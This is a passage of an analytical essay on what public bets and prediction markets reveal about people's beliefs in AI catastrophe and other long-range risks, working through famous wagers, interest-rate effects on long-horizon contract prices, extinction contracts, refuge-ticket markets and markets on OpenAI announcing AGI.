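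Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how people respond, as with the warnings about overpopulation. Better forecasting wouldn't remove this problem, and most forecasters don't state what response they assume. Karger and colleagues avoided it in their Covid study by asking for one forecast without a new policy and another with the policy in force immediately. The Institute's panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel therefore probably assumed some government action when it estimated the risk of catastrophe, which would lower its estimates. If a minister took a low estimate as a reason to do nothing, the risk would probably be higher than the panel estimated.

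## Bets between individuals

A person who tells a survey that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone loses nothing by being wrong. To bet on it, they must find someone who disagrees, agree on exact terms, and pay if they lose. If the two publish their terms, neither can later claim to have forecast something milder. If both are betting to win, the odds they accept also show the minimum or maximum probability each assigns to the event.

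### What the odds reveal

Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Marcus would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't. If Remmelt gives a crash a probability of p, he expects to gain when

25,000p > 5,000(1 − p)

which is true if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. Marcus expects to gain if his own probability is below that. The bet therefore sets a minimum for one of them and a maximum for the other, but Remmelt might believe 20% or 90%. In general, a person who risks S to win W reveals a probability of at least S/(S + W).

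People who dislike risk want better odds than this before they accept a bet, so the real disagreement is often larger than the odds imply. The limits don't hold if a bettor wants something other than the money, such as publicity.

Bets at even odds reveal the least about how likely the bettors think an event is. Long Bets, a website where public figures bet on the distant future and the winnings go to charity, accepts only even-money bets, which the essayist Gwern complains about in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Two people can bet against each other there only if their probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the worried participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, so at even odds both groups would want to bet against a catastrophe.

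### Metal prices, 1980 to 1990

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought a growing population would make resources cheaper in the long run, because high prices lead people to use less, recycle, and look for new supplies and substitutes. In 1980, Simon invited Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose a ten-year period and $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket rose, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell.

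Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* puts the fall in real prices at 36%, while Reason's obituary of Ehrlich, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), puts it at more than 50%. Both figures may be based on the same payment, with only one adjusted for inflation. $576 is 58% of the original $1,000, but 36% of about $1,590, the value of that $1,000 in 1990 dollars.

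Many people took the result as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested this by replaying the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

HumanProgress replied with a different measure, the number of hours a manual worker must work to buy the metals. By this measure Simon wins about 54% of the periods, and about 70% after leaving out years when the United States was at war. The contract's war clause, however, cancelled the bet only if the country was at war on one particular day in September 1990. HumanProgress also counts the War on Terror as a war, and the ten years to 2008 gave Ehrlich his best result in Kiel and colleagues' data. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of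 whether people are becoming better off, but using them changes the bet the two men made, because rising wages can make a metal more affordable even as its real price goes up.

Both replays also look more precise than they are. Ninety-nine overlapping periods contain only about ten separate decades, so 61.6% is not clearly different from 50%. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which treats the bet as Simon short-selling the metals Ehrlich picked, finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he picks them carefully.

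One decade of prices was therefore weak evidence about who understood scarcity. If Simon's theory gave a fall in price a 60% chance and Ehrlich's gave it 30%, the result should only double the odds in favor of Simon's theory. Metal prices were also a poor substitute for Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s. That forecast was already wrong when he signed the contract, which counts against him much more than the metal prices do.

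Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a bet on 15 other trends, including global temperature and cropland per person. Simon declined, comparing it to betting on the condition of the running track when the argument was about how fast the athletes would run. Ehrlich and Simon were each willing to bet on measures that suited their own theories. Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, but he had expected some of them and denied that they would make people worse off.

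### A biological catastrophe by 2020

In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties. UnHerd quotes the terms, which required a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker argued from the base rate. Nothing of the kind had ever happened, and the anthrax letters, one of the few successful acts of bioterror, had killed five people.

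Covid caused far more than a million casualties before the bet's deadline. Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker won if it spread from an animal without human error. In June 2021, Rees asked in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021) whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Ridley thought that Rees had won but would probably have to pay. Nobody appears to have announced a result since.

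The terms were exact about the size and date of the event, but the two men disagreed about its cause, and the evidence for that may never be good enough to settle the bet. A bet on a catastrophe "caused by AI" could have the same problem, because survivors of an engineered pandemic might not know whether its makers had used an AI system. Bettors could instead agree to divide the stake according to the probability that a panel gives to each cause.

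### The Turing test by 2029

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to tell them apart.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets demanding terms. In each trial, three judges each spend two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed an easier test in 2014, Kurzweil dismissed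 the result, although he stood to gain from it.

A computer could fail even if the judges could not tell it from a person. If they ranked it and the three people at random, it would meet the ranking condition 56% of the time. The rules call for at least three trials but don't say how to combine the results. If the trials are independent, such a computer would meet the ranking condition in at least one of three trials 92% of the time, but in all three only 18% of the time. A committee will have to decide how to combine them. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on it and choose the third member together. The rules also exclude any human participant whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even an external computer, so eligible participants may be scarce by 2029.

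The bet is still open. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 524 forecasters together give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

### Payment in advance

Simon could collect from Ehrlich because both of them survived the decade. Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the optimist instead pays at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

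The economist Caplan (2017) published a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with the wrong goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs if they inherit more than $200 from him.

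A payment that doubles in 13 years earns a real interest rate of

2^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5% a year

A lender would normally compare this with a safe investment. Suppose Caplan gives doom a probability of p and could earn a real return of r elsewhere. He breaks even when

200(1 − p) = 100(1 + r)^13

so

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real return elsewhere | What $100 becomes in 13 years | Break-even chance of doom |
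|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

On this reading, a lender who could earn 4% elsewhere and still accepts the bet must put the chance of doom below 17%.

However, this treats the end of the world like a borrower's bankruptcy, which would leave the lender's other investments intact. The end of the world would make those worthless too. If Caplan would otherwise have invested the $100, he should compare 200(1 − p) with 100(1 + r)^13 × (1 − p). The (1 − p) cancels, so he should accept the bet whenever he expects to earn less than 5.5% elsewhere, even if he thinks doom is 90% likely. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. We can infer limits on his beliefs from the table's figures only if he would otherwise have used the money for something that doom before 2030 would not spoil, such as spending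 it in 2017.

The economist Scott Sumner raised the same problem from the borrower's side. He asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid if the world ended either. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 4% after inflation, he should prefer the bank to Caplan, however likely he thinks doom is. Accepting Caplan's terms is evidence of a pessimist's beliefs only if he can't borrow more cheaply and will spend the money before the deadline.

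Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

Another reader of Caplan's post described a bet on what happens after superintelligent AI is created. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, he should expect to profit if he thinks that combination has more than a 1% chance. The bet has no deadline, so he can never officially lose.

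### Larger and shorter bets on doom

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has taken the pessimistic side of two bets. In 2024 he told Vasco Grilo that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. Grilo reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

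In 2026, Caplan made a second bet, with Colbourn, on the terms Yudkowsky had accepted. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world reaches 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan pointed out that he would double his money in under four years this time. He added that AI had progressed faster since 2017 than most people expected, so the pessimists should think their side of the bet had improved too.

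| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Real interest a year | Break-even chance of doom at a 4% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 17% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in 2028 | 21% | 42% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | over 19% | about 42% |

At 21% interest, the bet is harder to explain as just a loan, because few people with good credit would borrow at that rate unless they had a fair chance of never repaying. But Colbourn said he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, though he worried that the rate might rise. He gave himself about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, which roughly matches the odds, and conceded that he might lose a little on average.

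Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't act on their beliefs. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone who thinks doom by 2030 is 50% likely also sees a 50% chance of having to repay the debt. Banks also lend mainly to people with an income or property, and pessimists who hope to prevent the catastrophe may find a good reputation more useful than the pleasures they could buy with borrowed money.

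### What money is worth after the transition

Colbourn wanted the €10,000 to reach PauseAI in 2024 because he thought it could do far more good then than €20,000 could in 2028. This reason has little to do with his probability of doom. If he valued a euro in 2024 three times as highly as one in 2028, he would gain by accepting €10,000 and repaying €20,000 even if he was certain that everyone would survive. Grilo, who planned to give his winnings to animal welfare groups, expected his money to do nearly as much good in 2028 as in 2024. Two people who differed in this way about when money does the most good could both be pleased with the bet even if they agreed completely about AI.

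Colbourn also expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double if the world survived, which would make repayment easy. A prosperous transition could raise returns everywhere, in which case Caplan would get his full $200 but would have made more by buying shares in 2017. Everyone with savings faces a similar choice, so some economists try to infer beliefs about AI from market interest rates.

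The problem also affects bets that both sides expect to survive. Caplan describes one in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, with both sums adjusted for inflation. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. By the usual formula, he should accept the bet if he thinks the combined chance of the two extremes is more than 17%.

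That figure is right only if a dollar is equally valuable in all these worlds. Suppose instead that an extra dollar is worth half as much to Karnofsky when his income doubles, and that his income follows world output. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, output would be 1.8 times today's level by 2044, and losing $1,000 would feel like losing about $560 now. Winning $5,000 after a fourfold boom would feel like winning $1,250. If a boom is the only extreme he considers likely, he needs to give it a probability of 31% for the bet to be worthwhile. If he expects a collapse instead, 5% is enough, because winning $5,000 would feel like winning $10,000. He could therefore have accepted the bet with quite different beliefs about the future.

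### Default

Caplan's readers worried about a more ordinary risk, that someone would forget the bet or refuse to pay. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), an economist thanks an opponent for offering to pay and tells him he might be surprised how many people have reneged on such bets. The economist noticed only while writing the post that, under one clause, the opponent owed him nothing.

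The risk of default considerably narrows the range of beliefs at which a bet is worth making. If Caplan could earn 4% elsewhere and thinks there is a 10% chance that a surviving Yudkowsky won't pay, his break-even chance of doom falls from 17% to 7.5%. The risk is greatest with the most sincere pessimists, since somebody who still expects the end within months has little reason to save for a debt. Grilo calculated that he would do as well as with shares if he received, on average, 60% of what Colbourn owed him, and he expected to receive about 90%.

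Collateral would protect the optimist, but it tends to defeat the purpose of the bet. Colbourn considered pledging his house, until someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce the contract. He also considered locking cryptocurrency in an automatic contract, but the deposit would have to be far larger than the debt in case prices fell. Another participant in the discussion objected that a pessimist who can lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 would do better to spend his own money. Prediction markets have a similar problem because they require traders to deposit money in advance.

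That leaves reputation as security, and Colbourn said he valued his more than the sums at stake. Reputation is reasonable security for a public campaigner, but relying on it limits such bets to people who care about their reputations.

### Settling a bet about a strange world

Caplan and Yudkowsky made their bet easy to settle mainly by requiring very little proof of survival. Caplan wins if even one human is alive on the Earth's surface. If everyone seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of a superhuman AI, the world counts as not ended, even if an AI might be deceiving them all. These terms make the bet clearer, but they cover only one of the outcomes people worry about. Caplan would also win if a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, or if humans survived without any control over their future.

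Karnofsky instead let Caplan, the other party to the bet, decide who won, trusting Caplan's honesty more than he trusted official statistics to remain meaningful. Caplan has to estimate what world output "conceptually" is, including anything that autonomous machines build in space for their own purposes. A rule based on official statistics would be easier to apply but might miss the kind of economy Karnofsky has in mind.

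A third approach uses many measurable conditions. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer proposed to bet that the American economy would still be normal in three years. Mantic lists his terms, which must all hold for him to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, output between 30% below and 35% above its starting level, and no occupational category may have lost half its jobs. Further conditions cover productivity, share prices, inflation and profits.

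The limits are so wide that breaching one would usually take a dramatic event. Even 17% unemployment, which is higher than in the worst month of the 2020 pandemic, would count as normal. But each condition adds a way to lose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war or a financial crisis. Someone who is 98% sure of each of eight independent conditions should be only 85% sure of all eight.

### Who bets, and why

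The stakes in most of these bets are trivial to the bettors. Simon first proposed $10,000 and then cut it to $1,000, to Ehrlich's annoyance. Yudkowsky received less than $8 for each year of his bet. One of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of proving sincerity about the fate of the world with such small sums. A public bettor also risks embarrassment, which may matter more than $100. Ehrlich's lost bet was still in his obituary more than 35 years after he paid up. But nobody knows how much that embarrassment is worth to a bettor, so it is impossible to infer a probability from the odds.

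Bettors may also be willing to pay for publicity. Colbourn said a major reason for his bet was to show how seriously he took the danger, and that getting even one more person to take it as seriously would be a success. Some participants in the discussion thought such motives made bets less useful as evidence of what people believe. Because Colbourn stated his reasons, readers can at least discount the odds accordingly.

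A long winning record is also hard to interpret, because bettors choose their opponents. One reader suggested that Caplan's real talent was for finding people willing to make bad bets. Someone who accepts only even-money bets they are 95% likely to win has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row, without any unusual insight. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions.

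The people who bet on doom are not representative of those who worry about it. Colbourn is the borrower in two of the three bets in the table, and Yudkowsky, the other borrower, was half joking. Moderates have less reason to take part, since an extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist can offer each other better terms than either would get from a moderate. Colbourn wanted to bet against people who dismiss the danger, and publicly offered bets of up to $250,000. In nearly a year he found one taker, for about $30. Several others volunteered after seeing his bet with Grilo, but most came from the same community and already thought AI was a serious risk.

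## Prediction markets on distant outcomes

Colbourn spent nearly a year looking for people to bet against. A prediction market makes that search unnecessary by matching people who want opposite sides of a question. It holds both stakes until the question settles and publishes the price of every trade. For questions that settle within weeks, the prices are usually decent forecasts. For questions that take ten years to settle, they can be almost meaningless, even if every trader is well informed, and prices on extinction would be even worse forecasts.

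### From a price to a probability

A typical contract, called Yes, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Its opposite, No, pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Exactly one will pay, so the two together cost $1. If Yes trades at 30 cents, No costs 70. The traders supply the whole dollar themselves. They are betting against each other, not against a casino, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *It's Not On The House* (2026).

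Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying Yes at 30 cents. Someone who gives it a 20% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying No at 70 cents. If traders want to put more money on Yes than on No, the price of Yes rises until the two sides balance. The price ends up within the range of the traders' beliefs, which is why people read 30 cents as a 30% chance.

The exact price depends on how people bet. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) reviews the main cases. If traders have logarithmic utility, a particular form of risk aversion, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If they are indifferent to risk and each stakes the same fixed budget, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%. The average is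 80%, but the price will be 71 cents, because at that price 71% of traders buy Yes, 29% buy No, and their stakes exactly cover the payouts. So a price can differ from the average belief by nine points even when the market works perfectly. A price that matches the average belief will also be wrong if that belief is wrong.

### Ten years of waiting

None of this takes account of time. Consider an event with a true chance of 3% in the next ten years, an exchange that pays no interest on stakes, and a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere becomes

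1.04^10 = $1.48

If the correct probability is 3%, a Yes contract is worth 3 cents on average when it settles, so today it is worth 3/1.48 = 2.0 cents. A No contract is worth 97/1.48 = 65.5 cents today, which is its price when Yes trades at 34.5 cents. A trader who believes the correct figure will buy Yes below 2.0 cents and buy No when Yes is above 34.5 cents, but has no reason to trade at any price in between, even if the market shows 5% or 30%.

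If q is the trader's probability and G is what a dollar elsewhere grows to, the two limits on the price of Yes are

q/G and 1 − (1 − q)/G

The gap between them is 1 − 1/G, whatever the trader believes. At 4% a year, the gap is about 4 cents for a contract that settles in one year, 18 cents for one that settles in five and 32 cents for one that settles in ten.

If everyone holds to settlement and trades only for profit, a ten-year market can only produce prices between 32.4 and 67.6 cents, even for an event that nearly everybody considers very unlikely. Someone certain that the event won't happen values a No contract at only 67.6 cents, so nobody will bet against the event while Yes is below 32.4. By the same reasoning, nobody will buy Yes above 67.6. A dollar invested elsewhere doubles in about 18 years, so in markets that take longer than that to settle, the two limits cross and a buyer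 and a seller could not both expect to gain at any price.

Traders can sell before settlement. The calculation ignores this option, and Page and Clemen say theirs does too. Reselling helps a trader who expects other people to change their minds soon, but the next owner faces the same wait for the money. Page and Clemen found that people do trade at prices these limits rule out, in markets with more than a year to run. They suggested that the buyers may enjoy gambling or want the price to impress an audience, so the people left trading at extreme prices may be those who care least about being right.

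Waiting for a payout also pushes prices towards 50 cents, so contracts on unlikely events end up overpriced and those on likely events underpriced. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who corrects a two-cent error earns 10% by buying Yes but only 2.5% by buying No, which costs four times as much. If traders need a 5% return to justify the wait, they will correct a price that is two cents too low but not one that is two cents too high.

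### Paying interest on stakes

An exchange can shrink the gap by paying interest while it holds the money. The table repeats the 3% example with interest on the market value of each position. It assumes the price stays constant until settlement and the trader invests the interest elsewhere as it arrives.

| Return elsewhere | Interest on the position | Yes is worth | No is worth | No reason to trade while Yes is at |
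|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 2.0 cents | 65.5 cents | 2.0–34.5 cents |
| 4% | 3.5% | 2.8 cents | 91.5 cents | 2.8–8.5 cents |
| 4% | 4% | 3.0 cents | 97.0 cents | no gap |
| 7% | 3.5% | 2.0 cents | 65.4 cents | 2.0–34.6 cents |

Interest of 3.5% removes most of the gap for someone who would otherwise keep the money in a savings account. Someone who would otherwise own shares, and expects them to return 7%, still faces a gap about as wide as the saver would face without interest.

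The two largest exchanges now pay traders a return on some open positions. Kalshi, which American regulators supervise, offers 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. It paid 4.05% when the scheme began in October 2024 and can change the rate at any time, so a trader can't count on today's rate for ten years. As of March 2026, Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, paid 4% on positions in 13 listed events, all political and none about AI.

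In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the economist Caleb Maresca (2026) points out another weakness. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who bought $500 of contracts and saw the price halve would earn interest on only $250. Hardly any long markets had reached settlement under the new rules, so Maresca tested them in a simulation with language models as traders. Moving settlement from four days to two years made prices less accurate by 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83% of that loss. The share of wealth the traders put into the market fell to 17% with the two-year wait and rose back to 62% with interest.

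The loss of 0.72 points is far smaller than the 6 points that theory predicted. This could mean that the problem is milder than economists thought, or that language models are less prone to it than most traders, which some earlier experiments suggest. The two-year horizon is also only a fifth of the one in the table, and the models traded with imaginary money that was not their own.

Polymarket has another way to release stakes early. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a trader holds No on the first and No on the second. At least one of these contracts must pay, so the exchange can give the trader $1 immediately and replace both with a single Yes on the third candidate, which pays in the one case where both No contracts would have paid. This would also work for a question about the decade in which AGI arrives, provided the options covered every possibility, including never.

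### How accurate prices have been

Page and Clemen tested their theory on Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed. Across all horizons, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, as the theory predicted, and the error was larger more than 100 days before settlement. Buying above 50 cents and selling below it would have earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data, but that return was worth nothing to a trader whose discount rate was 25%. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000.

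| Study | Market | Sample | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | Intrade, 2002–2007 | 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets | longest market 649 days |
| Le | Kalshi and Polymarket, to the end of 2025 | 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts | "over one month" |
| Gebele and Matthes | Polymarket, to the end of 2025 | 154,298 daily prices in 4,273 markets | "over 180 days" |

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, has by far the most data. Le estimates a slope b, where the true odds of an event are roughly the market's odds raised to the power b. A slope of 1 means prices are calibrated, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. At more than a month, the slope varies widely by subject, from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.20 for finance and 1.73 for politics.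 A political contract priced at 10 cents that far ahead has about a 2% chance of paying out, and one at 70 cents has about an 81% chance, ignoring a smaller correction that Le also estimates.

Le's longest time range groups trades made five weeks before settlement with trades made two years before. His six subjects don't include technology, so he gives no slope for AI. He also excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95, where many contracts on catastrophes would trade.

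In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) study contracts that Le leaves out, those whose outcome seems almost certain. On Polymarket, traders could bet on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No cost about 96 cents. Buyers of No were probably just earning 4.2% for tying up their money for most of a year, so the price doesn't imply that traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance.

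Gebele and Matthes treat every price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. In their sample, each extra year before settlement widens the gap between near-certain prices and actual results by about 6 cents. They estimate the discount from the highest prices at each horizon, and correcting for it removes between 48% and 88% of this effect. On this account, most of the apparent error in long markets comes from the discount for waiting. Kalshi's near-certain prices stay closer to $1 than Polymarket's, which is consistent with this explanation, although the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

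I would treat the 48–88% figure with some caution, because the sample leaves out contracts that looked almost certain and later reversed sharply. The favourite often lost in those contracts, so the remaining favourites would win more often than their prices implied even if the market had been perfectly calibrated. Longer contracts have more time to reverse, so this selection may also explain part of the horizon effect.

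Bürgi, Deng and Whelan offer another explanation, which doesn't involve waiting. They found that modest disagreement among Kalshi's traders, together with a small tendency to overstate small probabilities, is enough to reproduce the bias they observed. None of these studies measures calibration anywhere near ten years ahead. Page and Clemen's longest market ran for 649 days, and Le's data span only four and a half years.

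### Play money, and no money

Manifold, another forecasting site, uses play money. Its users can't put that money in a bank, so a 4% return elsewhere is no reason to stay out of a long market. But they can use it in other markets on the site, and a user who wants to climb the rankings will prefer questions that settle soon. Metaculus combines probabilities stated by its users instead of running a market. Someone who believes 3% can enter 3% without finding an opponent or tying up money, so the gap disappears. But nobody earns money by correcting the others, and a forecaster who has thought about the question for a year may count for little more than one who has thought about it for a minute.

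Giving up the money may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had people trade on geopolitical events and state a probability before every trade. When the researchers combined these probabilities using methods that had worked on earlier questions, the result was at least as accurate as the market price. The same people produced both forecasts, so differences between participants can't explain the result. The questions resolved in much less than ten years, but the case for polls should be stronger at long horizons, where markets have a handicap that polls don't.

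### Contracts on extinction

A Yes contract on human extinction is worth nothing to a buyer who plans to hold it, even one who thinks extinction is 90% likely, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. Paying traders interest can't solve this problem.

The No side is just as uninformative. Doom would also wipe out the buyer's other investments, so its probability cancels out, as it does in Caplan's loan to Yudkowsky. A ten-year No contract is therefore worth 67.6 cents to everyone who can earn 4% elsewhere. Because the probability of extinction affects the value of neither contract, traders would make the same offers whether or not they agreed about it.

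If the exchange paid no interest, nobody would trade while Yes was between 0 and 32.4 cents, so the price would stay wherever the last gambler or campaigner had left it. If it paid the full 4%, No would be worth $1 and Yes would fall to zero, however much danger everyone saw, even though paying interest makes ordinary long contracts more accurate. We should expect a low price whether the danger is large or small, so a low price is practically no evidence of safety.

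A pessimist might still buy Yes at 2 cents, hoping to sell at 5 after some frightening news. That can work if the next buyer has the same plan, but a Yes contract never pays out, so its price would track what traders expect other traders to do. Bets paid in advance avoid this problem, but an exchange that holds both stakes until settlement can't offer them.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed a cleverer fix in *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Traders need something they can buy now that keeps its value until very close to the end of the world. He suggested tickets to a refuge, such as a mine with years of food and power. Its residents would be forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a given period, and people could trade tickets years ahead.

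Each refuge might have a matching holiday resort with its own tickets. Both kinds of ticket could be valid only if, say, the United States and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. The price of a resort ticket would then reflect the chance of that break, and the price of a refuge ticket would also reflect the chance that a disaster follows in which the refuge would save its occupants.

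For example, suppose that the break has a 10% chance, that a stay at the resort is worth $1,000, and that a place in the refuge is worth $50,000 in a disaster and nothing otherwise. If a disaster follows the break 5% of the time, then, ignoring interest,

resort ticket: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

refuge ticket: 0.1 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $250

The ratio is 2.5. If the chance of a break doubled, both prices would double and the ratio would stay the same. A change in interest rates wouldn't affect the ratio either, since both tickets are for the same date. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore recommends trading one ticket directly for the other. It also lists risks that the comparison doesn't remove, such as arriving too late or finding that the administrators won't honour the ticket.

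We could turn the ratio into a probability only if we knew how many stays at the resort a place in the refuge is worth, such as fifty, and hardly anyone knows what they would pay for a place in the refuge. Changes in the ratio are more useful. If it fell by half on the day two countries signed a treaty, that would suggest that traders thought the treaty had halved the danger, whatever they thought the place was worth.

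The refuge-ticket scheme suits nuclear war and pandemics much better than superhuman AI. *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that it works only if shelters help, ticket owners have time to reach one, and people still respect the tickets. One of Hanson's readers expected those in power to confiscate them. If traders came to expect an AI that would find and open every refuge, tickets would become worthless, and their low price would wrongly suggest that the risk of disaster was low.

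*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* raises an objection that applies even if the tickets work. Markets become accurate partly by moving money from bad forecasters to good ones, but anyone who bets on a catastrophe is proved right, and makes money, only if it happens. Until then, a trader who always underprices disasters earns a little in every quiet year and has more to trade with the next.

Traders could instead bet on how people will bet later, when the danger is closer, which *Bets on an Extreme Future* considers perhaps the best method available. A contract might pay one cent in 2030 for each percentage point in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median estimate that year. Traders would probably still be alive to collect. But the contract forecasts an opinion, so it helps only if the 2030 panel can judge the risk better than we can now. Self-resolving markets have the same weakness.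 A contract on a smaller disaster, such as an AI accident that kills fifty people, at least depends on a real event, but somebody still has to judge how much evidence such an accident provides about the risk of extinction.

### Betting on an announcement

People trade on artificial general intelligence, mostly on whether OpenAI will say that it has built it. One Polymarket contract covered announcements made by the end of 2025. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records 1,000 traders, $358,000 in volume, and a Yes price of a tenth of a cent in the final trades. The successor contract, which runs to the end of 2026, stood at 12% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

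Kalshi's version has several deadlines. Solflare's undated listing, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, shows a 15% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Together these imply a chance of about 13% in each year from 2027 to 2029, if OpenAI hasn't already made the announcement. The Information reported that Manifold's users thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Kalshi's traders are forecasting an announcement, so their earlier dates don't necessarily mean they are more optimistic about AGI itself. OpenAI could announce AGI years before most people would accept the claim, or it could build AGI without calling it that.

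Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". The rule is clear, but it lets the company decide the result, and an employee who knows about a planned announcement could trade on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who just wants an accurate price. That is right if the insider only knows the outcome, but one who can also choose it might change the event to win the bet. The sums bet on AGI are probably too small to tempt OpenAI to do this.

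Polymarket's 2025 contract relied mainly on official information from OpenAI but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket classes the 2026 contract as having multiple sources and no tie-break. If an executive told an interviewer that the company had "basically" built AGI, newspapers reported this as an announcement, and the press office said it wasn't one, the official information and the reporting would conflict, and the rules don't say which takes precedence.

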